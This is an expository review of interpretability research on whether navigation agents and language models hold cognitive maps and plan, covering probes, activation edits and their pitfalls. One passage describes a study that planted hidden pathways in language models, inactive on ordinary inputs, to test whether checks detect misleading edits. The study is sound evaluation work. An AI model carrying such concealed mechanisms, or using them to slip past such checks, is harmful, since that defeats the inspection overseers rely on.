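Coordinates give only the positions of places. To read the relations between places out of the taxi network trained on random wandering, Beckmann and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each kind of move, such as "north" or "north-east". Each probe used the network's activations during a ride to predict its internal pattern for the next intersection. At intersections left out of the probes' training, the prediction was closest to the correct neighbour for 89.2 per cent of legal moves. This is closer to a test for a map because it measures whether the network encodes which place leads to which.

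### How a probe can mislead

Suppose a network has one unit for each room of a 50-room building, and each unit switches on only in its own room. Nothing in the network records which rooms are close together, but a linear probe can still report the agent's position almost perfectly by giving each unit a weight equal to its room's coordinate. The geometry is then in the probe's weights, which it learned from the true positions in its training data. Testing the probe on rooms left out of its training will expose this, because it couldn't have learned their weights. Leaving out random moments isn't enough, because the training data would still include every room.

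A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can compute even more of the answer itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether probes can decode the layout of grid worlds from the activations of a language model acting in them. On grids of 11 by 11 squares, where the nonlinear probe did best, it correctly identified 75.7 per cent of squares and a linear probe 39.1 per cent. The researchers concluded that the model encodes the layout nonlinearly. That may be right, but the nonlinear probe may also have computed part of the layout itself. It located the agent and the goal roughly but the walls poorly, and the walls determine which squares connect.

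Sometimes the information read out of an agent's memory was already in its input. An agent that receives its coordinates at every step will have them somewhere in its activations, and so will a network with random connections. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a less obvious case, based on a theorem by Floris Takens. If a system's state takes n numbers to describe, recording just one number from it at 2n + 1 successive moments usually captures the whole state in a distorted form. A network that only stores its recent inputs can therefore appear to have reconstructed a hidden world.

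Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present, not that the agent uses it.

### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues built an agent that had few ways to navigate without a map. It moved through digital copies of real houses and could not see, hear or touch anything. At each step it received the position of its goal and its own position and heading, all relative to its starting point. It could go forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal. Its memory was a recurrent network whose design did not favour a map. The network held 3,072 numbers and began each journey blank. Reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for reducing the shortest walkable distance to the goal, and for arriving.

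In 1,008 test journeys through 18 houses it had never entered, the agent reached its goal 95.1 per cent of the time. Its path efficiency, the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, averaged 62.9 per cent, with failed journeys counted as zero. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits. Its path efficiency was 46 per cent, even though they supplied the direction to turn at each wall.

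The agent had no collision sensor, but it could detect a wall when a forward step did not change its position as expected. A linear probe predicted from the agent's memory whether the last move had ended in a collision, with 98 per cent accuracy. Using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers, it reached 96 per cent. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. An untrained network would have been a stricter comparison, because the evidence of a collision is already in the inputs.

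The agent also relied on information from much earlier in its path. Without memory, it almost never reached its goal, and its performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of walking.

### Passing the memory on

The main experiment resembles the one in which an experimenter carried chimpanzees around an enclosure while hiding food. After the first agent reached its goal, the researchers copied its final memory into a second agent of the same design, which started from the same point with the same goal. The second agent had learned to use such memories in other houses, so any information it had about this house came from the copy. Its path efficiency was 85.0 per cent.

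The researchers ran two controls. In one, the second agent started with a memory of all zeros, to measure how well it does with no information about the house. In the other, it received the memory of an untrained network that they had moved along the first agent's path, to test whether passing the journey through any recurrent network is enough. The untrained network's memory was no more useful than the blank one. With the trained memory, the second agent did better than in either control, by 13 points in path efficiency and 4 points in success rate.

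The 13-point gap over the controls is a better measure of what the memory contributed than the 22-point gap between 62.9 and 85.0. The controls must have scored about 72 per cent, well above the first agent's 62.9. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, because the researchers dropped the journeys on which the first agent had failed. Those journeys score zero, and without them the first agent's efficiency would be about 66 per cent.

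The researchers also started the second agent at the goal and sent it back to the starting point. It did as well as on the outward journey, within the margin of error. A stored list of turns would have helped little in the opposite direction, so the memory evidently contains some information about the space.

The memory may not contain much beyond the route, however. In a sample of 216 journeys, 62 per cent included at least one excursion, a loop out and back that took 101 steps on average. The second agent skipped many of these. The researchers made larger errors when reading the first agent's past positions from its memory if those positions were on an excursion, so the memory seems to lose detours. The second agent may have taken a shorter route partly because the dead ends were missing from its copy.

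The second agent also crossed floor that the first had never touched, for example by cutting diagonally across a room. But on journeys where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path was on average only 32 centimetres from the nearest point of the first agent's path, little more than a single step. On the return journey, the average distance was 55 centimetres. In Tolman's terms, this looks more like a strip-map with the detours trimmed off than a comprehensive map, and a trimmed strip-map would also work for the way back.

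### Drawing the floor plan

Wijmans and colleagues then trained a decoder, a neural network with several layers, to draw a floor plan from the first agent's final memory. The plan covered only places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path, and the test houses were new to both the decoder and the agent. The score, called intersection over union, is the area that the drawn and real floor plans share, divided by the area they cover together. The trained agent's memory scored 32.5 per cent on average, about the same as two shapes of 100 squares each that share 49 squares. The untrained network's memory scored 12.5 per cent.

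Some of each drawing came from the decoder. When the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, because it had learned from other houses that corridors have two sides. The decoder for the untrained network had the same chance to learn about corridors, so this doesn't explain the gap between the two scores. But the gap may exist because the trained memory holds a clearer record of the path. A useful further control would be a decoder that receives the path as a list of positions. If its floor plans were just as good, the memory would contain a record of the journey, which the decoder turns into a map.

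The researchers also trained an agent in a single house, with coordinates fixed to that house. It memorized the shortest paths and succeeded on 100 per cent of journeys there and none elsewhere. Its knowledge of the house was in its connections, not in its memory of the journey. A decoder trained and tested in that house could have learned the floor plan from the answers alone, so a fair test needs houses that are new to both the agent and the decoder.

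Wijmans and colleagues are careful about the word "map". They note that O'Keefe and Nadel required an animal with a cognitive map to reach a goal from any starting point without being told where that point is. The experimenters always give the blind agents exact coordinates, so the agents don't need to do path integration.

### Agents that can see

The same decoding test was inconclusive for agents with a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in front of it. The overlap with the true floor plan was 40.1 per cent for the trained network's memory and 42.9 per cent for the untrained one. On another measure, which averages the accuracy on open and blocked squares so that guessing scores 50 per cent, the trained network scored higher, with 61.8 per cent against 53.1. The test with a second agent was also uninformative, because sighted agents already navigate almost perfectly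 and a copied memory can hardly improve on that. The researchers suggest that such agents may keep a sparser record, such as which places connect, and rely on the camera for the details.

Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues had already found spatial information in sighted agents. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (2022), they read out which locations an agent could reach, whether its target was visible and how far it had come from its starting point. Masking a few critical units dramatically changed the agents' behaviour. But a camera shows open floor and visible targets directly, so only the distance from the start would require memory.

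Later work suggests that ordinary recurrent memory stores maps poorly in agents that can see. *Object Goal Navigation with Recursive Implicit Maps* (2023) compares agents that search for an object. Those with a plain recurrent memory did worst, finding it on 38.95 per cent of attempts. Agents that stored a sequence of past observations did 5.56 percentage points better, and those with a memory organised as a grid of map cells did better still, improving as the grid grew. Success rates don't show what any of these memories contain, though. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also identifies efficient spatial mapping as a particular difficulty for robots that learn the whole process from sensing to movement.

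Two studies from 2025 reach different conclusions about agents without a built-in map. Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained a recurrent agent in generated mazes with only sparse rewards. They found a strong linear match between its activity and the shape of its paths, and navigation got much worse when they disturbed the most informative dimensions of that activity. They conclude that the agent forms a world model, but a record of its own movements could produce the same match. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studies model-free agents in ForageWorld, a simulated foraging world. It reports signs of memory and planning, but states that the agents "do not yet use structured maps".

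### Place names in language models

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, a well-known study that involved no navigation, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed 39,585 place names into the Llama-2 language models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. Probes on the largest model reached an R² of 0.911 on places left out of their training, but only 0.359 for places within New York City.

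Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out the main weakness in their evidence. If the model has a separate feature for each country, a probe can assign each feature its country's coordinates and produce a world map that the model doesn't have. When they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data, the error more than doubled but stayed well below chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model represents space. Shortly afterwards, Chen, Gan and colleagues found in *More than Correlation* (2023) that editing spatial representations in two other language models affected their performance on a geographic task.

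*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) added a control that the 2023 study lacked. It used static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of 300 numbers summarising the words that tend to occur near it. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place name gave an R² of about 0.5 to 0.6. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which already identify the right place, reached 0.79, and the smallest Llama-2 model reached about 0.89 on the same places. The clues can be incidental, such as British spellings like "learnt" and "organising", which go with places further east.

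Barenholtz also showed that a high score requires little geography. A predictor that put every place at the average position of its country had an R² of about 0.96, better than Llama-2. Within countries, every method ordered places poorly. When he held back a whole continent, every method did worse than guessing that continent's average position. He doesn't conclude that language models lack a model of the world. Llama-2's typical error was 758 kilometres, against 2,448 for the Wikipedia vectors, so its information is more precise. But a high R² on place names is not evidence of a map, and even perfect coordinates would not show that the model knows any routes.

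### When a network has a world model

Researchers had been using "world model" for everything from a successful probe to a full simulator, so Li and colleagues proposed a criterion. A network turns an input into activations and the activations into an output. By their criterion, it contains a world model if a simple function can compute a simple description of the world's state from the activations. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the input is a camera image, the output drives the motors and the description is the robot's place on a floor plan.

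The researcher has to decide beforehand which functions count as simple, for example only linear ones. Otherwise the reading function could do all the work. Li and colleagues then add three conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read the same description from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it from the output. Otherwise the task itself required the network to compute the description.
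- It is *causal* if the description predicts some aspect of what the network does, including when a researcher changes the activations.

Li and colleagues doubted that the place-name result met the first condition, since word statistics already contain rough geography, and Barenholtz's figures give good reason for that doubt. The blind agents do meet this emergence condition, because they output only steps and turns, which don't contain a floor plan. The comparison with an untrained network is a reasonable stand-in for a test of the learning condition. But the floor-plan decoder had several layers, so the result counts only if the researcher accepts that as simple. The experiment with the second agent showed that the memory is useful to an agent trained on such memories, which is weaker than showing that the first agent relied on it.

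The criterion covers the current state of the world but not the effects of actions. A network could satisfy it by encoding only the agent's position, such as "column 3, row 4". A cognitive map would also include which squares connect.

### A map implied by competence

A probe needs access to an agent's activations, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a world model can be recovered from a sufficiently capable agent's choices alone. This model estimates the probability P that an action a in state s leads to state s′.

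The theorem assumes a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from any other, at least two actions, and probabilities that never change. The agent always sees which state it is in, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It must be able to pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, as well as goals of the form "do this sequence or that one". On every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The estimate P̂ that one can recover from its choices then satisfies

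|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.19 of the truth for sequences of 11 subgoals and within 0.06 for sequences of 101.

The proof uses a series of bets with different values of k. Suppose a sticky door opens on 80 per cent of pushes. The agent presses a red or blue button and then pushes the door ten times. With red, it wins if the door opens at most k times, and with blue, it wins if the door opens more than k times. Its choice of button shows which outcome is more likely. A perfect agent presses blue up to k = 7 and red from k = 8, because the chance of seven or fewer openings is 32 per cent and the chance of eight or fewer is 62 per cent. An observer can infer from this switch that the door's probability of opening is close to 0.8, without looking inside the agent.

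In an ordinary maze, where every move has only one possible outcome, P is either 0 or 1 and the bound is zero, so the agent's choices determine the layout exactly. If the agent must choose between "go through the north door of room 3 and arrive in room 5" and "go through it and arrive somewhere else", only one of these is possible, and an agent that picks the other always fails.

Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent pursues only goals it can achieve with its next move, its choices need not reveal anything about the environment's transition probabilities, even if the agent is perfect. They also tested their method of recovering a model from an agent's choices, using an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but they still recovered a fairly accurate model. The error shrank as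 the agent mastered longer goals.

The theorem establishes that the agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the right first move for every possible goal would meet the conditions, and so would count as containing a world model. Li and colleagues, by contrast, think a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a lookup table has no model of the game. The premise is also hard to check. Nobody can test a real agent on every goal, and although the proof needs only a limited set, those goals are bets on how often something will happen, which navigation tests rarely include.

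The theorem doesn't cover the blind agents, which cannot observe the walls. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment, provided that δ is below one half. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes admits is counterintuitive. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so after the first choice the agent can move at random until it finds the right door. It has to know which bet is better, but not how to get to the door. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. If the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the true state, an agent could succeed at all of them without knowing the layout.

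## Testing whether an agent plans with its map

Finding a map in a network's activations with a probe doesn't show that the network uses the map to choose its moves. *Before the Choice* (2026), a paper on language models, gives three reasons why a probe might find an agent's possible future moves in its activations. The activations may encode how the environment is laid out, the network may be working out where each option leads, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the answer itself. Only the second of these is planning, and more than one can be true at once.

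A causal intervention can separate these possibilities. The experimenter changes the supposed map inside the network and checks whether the behaviour changes to match. Suppose a network steers a taxi, and its activations represent the taxi as south of its destination. The experimenter rewrites them to represent the taxi as west of the destination. If the network relies on this information, it should now turn east instead of north, although the taxi has not moved. The experimenter has to write down the predicted turn in advance. A random change of equal size serves as a control, because disturbing a network often changes its behaviour anyway. Deleting part of the activations is simpler but less informative, since worse performance shows only that the deleted part mattered for something.

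### Three networks on a small grid

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained networks with the design of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on grids of four by four squares. Each square had a two-letter name, and the names changed from grid to grid, so a network could not memorise them. A walk was a line of text such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". Each network trained on a million grids, in one of three ways:

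- The random-walk network read walks of 120 random steps and learned to predict the next direction and square.
- The shortest-path network read a walk that visited all 16 squares exactly once, then had to write a shortest path between two of them. Training corrected only the path it wrote, not its predictions about the walk.
- The hybrid was the shortest-path network after further training, in which it read random walks of 10 to 50 steps. These always included every square that a shortest path might need.

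The random-walk network did well on tasks it had not trained on. On five-by-five grids it got 98.3 per cent of next steps right, and it could always complete a tour of every square by returning to the start. The shortest-path network scored 100 per cent on its own task and 0 when the walk it read had any other length. On five-by-five grids it found only 3.6 per cent of paths from one edge to the opposite one. Such a path takes four moves in the same direction, one more than a four-by-four grid allows. Part of this failure may be due to the length of the walk rather than the spatial task. A walk through all 25 squares is longer than the 16-square walks the network had trained on, and a change of length alone made it fail on the smaller grid.

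The hybrid's scores fell in between. It scored above 97 per cent on walks of 10 to 50 steps and found 78 per cent of the edge-to-edge paths. It averaged 42.2 per cent on five-by-five grids and 17.4 per cent on six-by-six grids. It found only 28.6 per cent of paths longer than six steps, the longest path length possible in its training.

The random-walk network also had a weakness. After two or three steps it was always right, and it strongly favoured going back the way it had come, which is always a legal move. Its accuracy then dropped to 71 per cent at around 11 steps and recovered to more than 96 per cent beyond 30, while the preference for reversing faded. Baumgartner and colleagues think the dip marks a switch from the reversing habit to a map. That is plausible, but the dip may also arise partly because much of the grid is still unvisited after 11 random steps, and no network could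 predict the random names of squares it has not read about. Either way, tests on short walks alone would have underestimated this network.

### Deleting the directions

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. In the random-walk network, a linear probe predicted a square's coordinates with an R² of 0.15 at layer 1 and about 0.93 at layer 8. The probe's directions for the two coordinates were almost at right angles, like the axes of a map. By the last two layers, the network's representations of squares had regrouped by the moves each square allows, with corners, edges and central squares in separate clusters. The shortest-path network represented squares that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid in nearly the same way.

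The researchers used loops to find out at which layer the network stops needing the record of its moves. After "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", the walk is back at "aa", which the network can work out only by combining all four directions. At the input to one layer, they zeroed the activations at every direction word except the last and left the square names unchanged. Only information that earlier layers had already copied from those words to other positions remained.

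In loops of 4 to 12 steps, deletion in the early layers left accuracy near zero, while deletion from layer 8 onward did not reduce it. Accuracy on two-step loops, which go out and straight back, recovered much sooner, reaching 65 per cent with deletion at layer 1 and 100 per cent at layer 2. Several parts of the first layer attend to the square before last, which is all the information a reversal needs. In the shortest-path network and the hybrid, accuracy rose gradually with depth. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these two networks keep computing position from the directions and never come to rely on a map.

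The jump at layer 8 coincides with the peak in readable coordinates, which supports the idea of a map. But by layer 8 the network may already have computed the answer "aa" and stored it at the final word. Deleting the earlier directions would then not change the answer, however the network had found it. The deletion also leaves the coordinates unchanged, so it can't show that the answer depends on them.

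Another of their experiments comes closer to an edit. The researchers took what the first layer computed at the last direction word of one walk and inserted it into another walk that ended in a different direction. In 97.4 per cent of trials, the network followed the inserted direction from its own current square. In 2.2 per cent, it named the square that belonged to the other walk. So the network combines a move with its own position, as an agent with a map would, but the researchers changed only the move, not the map.

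Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to larger grids and networks, since they used a tiny grid and a small network. They can describe how layer 1 handles a single move and where the coordinates end up, but not what the layers between do. They focused their causal analysis on the random-walk network, so they observed the shortest-path networks' failures but did not explain them.

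### How far this resembles Tolman's narrow maps

Tolman listed too many repetitions of one path among the causes of narrow maps. The shortest-path network seems only partly similar to his rats. It did well on the task it trained on and failed when the task changed, but it trained on a million different grids, so it repeated the form of its task rather than a single path. The two networks also received different feedback, since the random-walk network was corrected at every step and the shortest-path network only on its answers.

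The Manhattan taxi networks allow a cleaner comparison, because two of them differed only in their training routes, and varied training again went with the better map. Beckmann and colleagues edited the position encoded in each network. In the one trained on random wandering, the edit usually worked at 94.0 per cent of the intersections they could test, compared with 16.9 per cent in the one trained on perturbed shortest routes.

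Tolman claimed that an individual animal's map narrows as training continues. To test this in a network, a researcher would train it on random walks until it had a good map, then train it for a long time on a few shortest routes, and check whether the map deteriorated or only went unused. Packard and McGaugh's rats still knew the place after habit came to control their behavior. Baumgartner's hybrid was trained in the opposite order, from narrow to varied, and kept its old way of computing position.

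### Moving the taxi

Beckmann's edit is the most carefully measured of the position edits. The researchers averaged the activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which left a characteristic pattern u for each one. They then chose two intersections, X and T, both one move from the destination but in different directions. With the taxi at X, they changed the activations h at layer 11 to

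h + 1.5 u<sub>T</sub> − 1.5 u<sub>X</sub>

After the edit, the network made the turn that leads from T to the destination in 93 per cent of 200 test scenes. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8 per cent of scenes when the researchers used patterns from random intersections instead. Success also depended on the strength of the edit, falling to 49 per cent when they added the new pattern at strength 1 and subtracted the old one at strength 3.

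Whether an edit worked also depended on how the experimenters found the pattern. A linear probe identified the current intersection with 98.1 per cent accuracy, but edits along the probe's directions worked at most 59.0 per cent of the time. An edit may therefore fail because the experimenter changed the wrong pattern, even when the probe is perfectly accurate.

The position edit shows that the network uses its encoded position, but not that it uses the relations between places, because an agent with a stored habit for each combination of position and destination would also turn differently after the edit. Beckmann and colleagues tested the relations separately. They inserted the pattern for an intersection, gave the network a legal move, and looked at which intersection's pattern grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of streets.

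They also worked out how the network chooses among legal turns. Its activations contain a "goal compass" that encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. When the researchers set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they deleted the compass, the moves stayed legal but the network rarely reached distant destinations.

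This network therefore has a map and uses it, but the researchers found only that it heads roughly toward the destination, which is not the same as planning a route. Heading toward the destination works in a dense street grid but would fail in a maze where the route to the goal first leads away from it. The networks trained on shortest routes also had a working compass, despite their poor maps.

### Adding a passage to a maze

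Changing a connection between places tests a map more directly than changing the agent's position. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, did this with two transformers that solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of their mazes. The text for each maze listed the pairs of connected squares in random order, with a semicolon after each pair, and then gave the start and the goal. The transformer then wrote out the path. In both transformers, parts of the first layer combined information about the two squares of each pair at the semicolon after it.

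The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, and looked for the features that signalled each connection. The two transformers encoded word order differently. The one with rotary encoding, which uses the distance between words, had a single feature for each connection. The one that learned a separate code for every position in the text had two, one specific to the connection and one common to all connections. Spies and colleagues think this explains why Ivanitskiy and colleagues had failed to change the behaviour of a network of the second kind with linear probes, since a single direction would alter both features together.

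To add a passage, the researchers switched on its feature at every semicolon and checked whether the transformer took the correct path for the altered maze. To remove one, they wrote an extra connection into the text and set its feature to zero. Adding passages worked better than removing them. In the transformer with learned positions, adding a passage worked in 35 per cent of cases and removing one never did.

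This transformer could not handle a list of connections longer than those it had trained on, so it failed on the mazes with an extra connection even before anyone edited them. The zero is therefore not evidence that the network ignores its map. More surprisingly, the network could sometimes use a connection that existed only in its activations, although it failed when the same connection appeared in the text.

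The training mazes had no loops, so each had only one solution. If every square of a maze is already connected, an extra passage creates a loop and possibly a shortcut. The edit is then a version of Tolman's shortcut test in which the new path exists only inside the network. This is better evidence than moving the taxi that an encoded layout determines the route, although the 35 per cent success rate is modest.

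### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned the game from reward over 250 million moves, with no built-in model of how the game works. Its training was model-free, but that does not determine what the network learned to store.

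The agent's memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the eight-by-eight board, and it does three rounds of computation before each move. For each square, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the side from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was one of the four directions or "never". Probes that read the agent's memory far outperformed probes that read the board. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the agent had moved.

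The routes also developed as a plan should. They grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent dropped routes that would not work. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps before acting, the decoded routes became more accurate. In one set of levels, the agent had to avoid blocking a corridor with a box. A stored habit should not need more time for a longer corridor, but the agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels with a 2-square corridor and three extra steps with a 14-square corridor.

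Bush and colleagues then changed the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box a short or a long way to a target. Left alone, it took the short way. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the right direction to the first square of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. These are the success rates in per cent, with random patterns of similar size for comparison:

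| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random patterns | Box's route | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random patterns worked surprisingly often, probably because any disturbance on the short route can drive the agent off it, and their success varied widely between sets. The 56.2 per cent success rate for boxes at layer 1 is therefore fairly weak evidence, while the results at layer 3 are strong. The edits were less successful without the "never" patterns, especially for the agent's own route, so part of their effect came from closing the short route.

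A further experiment is harder to explain as disruption, because a disturbance may well make an agent take a longer route but is unlikely to make it solve a puzzle. The agent solved none of 200 levels in which it had to avoid blocking a corridor, unless it had extra time. Edits that inserted a step of the correct plan let it solve such levels without extra time.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied an agent of the same design and found the plan without probes. Of the 96 channels in its memory (a channel holds one number per square), 59 directly recorded future movements. The researchers erased what these "path channels" had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels.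 Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues could also see how the network builds a route. Some of its connections extend a path by one square in the direction of travel, and others make it turn. Where a path meets a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. They describe these connections as part of a learned transition model, a record of where each move leads. When they strengthened the connections by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained on 10-by-10 boards.

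The agent sees the whole board at every step, so it does not need to remember a layout. These experiments are therefore strong evidence of planning, but not of a cognitive map built through exploration. The researchers also changed the board during play. When a new wall blocked the agent's route, it planned another. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it changed its plan in only three of the five examples shown. Those examples were hand-made, but it would be unsurprising if the agent handled detours better than shortcuts, since its old plan still works when a shortcut opens.

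### Shortcuts without a planned route

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a small transformer to act in unfamiliar environments after reading a record of another agent's exploration, including where the reward was. In open five-by-five grids, it took shortcuts in over 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent for random choices, and the shortcuts often went through squares that did not appear in the record. Its activations also matched the shape of the grid more closely as the record grew longer.

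This looks like map use by Tolman's criteria, but the researchers concluded that the network works out the straight-line direction to the goal and moves that way, much as the taxi network follows its compass. When they blocked the network's access to its memories of the squares between its position and the goal, one layer at a time, it still chose correctly. Only memories of squares near its position or near the goal mattered at that point.

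In branching mazes modelled on Rosenberg's mouse labyrinth, heading straight for the reward doesn't work. Instead, while the network was still reading the record, it marked the memories that lay on the route from the entrance to the reward. When it later had to choose, it checked whether it was on that route and, if not, headed back toward the entrance. Fang and Rajan place this outside both model-based and model-free learning, because the network doesn't search at the moment of choice. Like replay, this method works out the route in advance, so blocking memories at the moment of choice can't rule out earlier planning.

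### Telling a map, a plan and a habit apart

A map stays the same whatever the agent's goal is. A plan contains future moves toward one goal, and a habit supplies only the next move. Each would lead the agent to respond differently to an edit.

If an experimenter changes a connection in an agent's map, every route that would use that connection should change, whatever the goal. If the experimenter changes a plan, the agent should follow the new route for several moves while the encoded layout stays the same. Changing what triggers a habit should change the next move but not any later moves the agent has worked out. All three changes can affect the next move, so an experimenter who records only that move can't tell them apart.

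The edits that succeed most often can be the least informative about whether an agent plans. In Taufeeque's agent, edits to the channels that pass on the next move worked 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 86.3 per cent for edits to the box routes. But the next-move channels are close to the output, and even an agent that acted only on habit would have something like them.

Baumgartner's shortest-path network doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. It solves grids it has never seen, so it can't be repeating stored routes. It seems to have learned a procedure for finding paths, but one that depends on the kind of walk it trained on, so "narrow" describes it better than "habitual".

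### Edits that mislead

An edit can fail even though the agent uses its map. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports an experiment that replaced a language model's activations for the agent's position or goal as it moved through a grid. Replacing them at a single layer changed the next action in none of 456 runs, while replacing them at all layers always changed it. This can happen because, as Li and colleagues explain, a transformer builds and reads its world model across many layers, so the unedited parts carry the old information forward and can override the change. But replacing the activations at every layer swaps much of the model's computation for another, so success there is only weak evidence of where the map is or what form it has.

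*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that inserting activations from a different spatial situation shifted a language model's answers most at layers 14 to 18 and had little effect in the final layers.

An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason, by pushing the network into a state that it never reaches on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example, which here becomes a network that decides whether it is in room A or room B. It receives four activations a, b, c and d, and three units compute

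- unit 1: 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- unit 2: b − 0.5
- unit 3: a + b − c − d

Each room has two positions. Any negative result becomes zero, and the network answers "room A" if the three units add up to more than zero. The experimenter subtracts the average activations in room B from those in room A and adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the activations in room B.

| Situation | a, b, c, d | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
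|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A, position 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Room A, position 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Room B, position 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room B, position 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room B, position 1, edited | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Room B, position 2, edited | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits produce the answer "room A", but at position 1 the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is never active in either room without an edit. The experiment therefore shows that the network can use this difference to answer "room A", but not that it normally recognises the room this way.

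Edits commonly push a network's activations outside their normal range, as Grant and colleagues found for three popular kinds of edit. This is often harmless, as when the difference does not affect later layers. They suggest moving edited activations back toward the natural ones, checking whether the edit switches on units that are normally silent, and repeating the edit in several contexts, because a change that has no effect in one may alter behaviour in another. In Bush and colleagues' experiments, edits failed when they were too weak to change the agent's plan and when they were so strong that they disturbed the rest of its activity.

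Measuring how far edited activations lie from natural ones can fail to catch misleading edits. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this method in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test sentence, so the researchers could tell which edits succeeded only because they activated a hidden pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at picking out those edits, where 0.5 is chance. The misleading edits were, if anything, closer to the natural activations than the sound ones.

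A better check was to hold the later units within their natural range and see whether the edit still worked. This check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units out of that range, but it was unreliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

The way the experimenter finds the edit also matters. Liu and Chen used a method that searches for whatever change produces the desired answer. When the planted pathways were of the kind visible in individual units, 81 to 100 per cent of the method's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits showed signs of this problem, but in an unmodified Qwen model about 30 per cent did in one deliberately difficult test. The tasks involved grammar and pronouns, so these rates may not apply to mazes. But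 an edit built from averages, like the one that moved the taxi, is less likely to use a hidden pathway by accident than one that an algorithm has optimised until it works.

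## Testing maps and planning in language models

Most of Tolman's tests can be given in writing. A tester describes some rooms and the doors between them in the prompt (the text that a language model receives), then describes a change and asks where to go. The taxi-route transformer had to learn Manhattan's layout during training, but here the prompt supplies the layout. The model can build a map from the description, but it may also find the answer just by rereading the prompt.

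### CogEval

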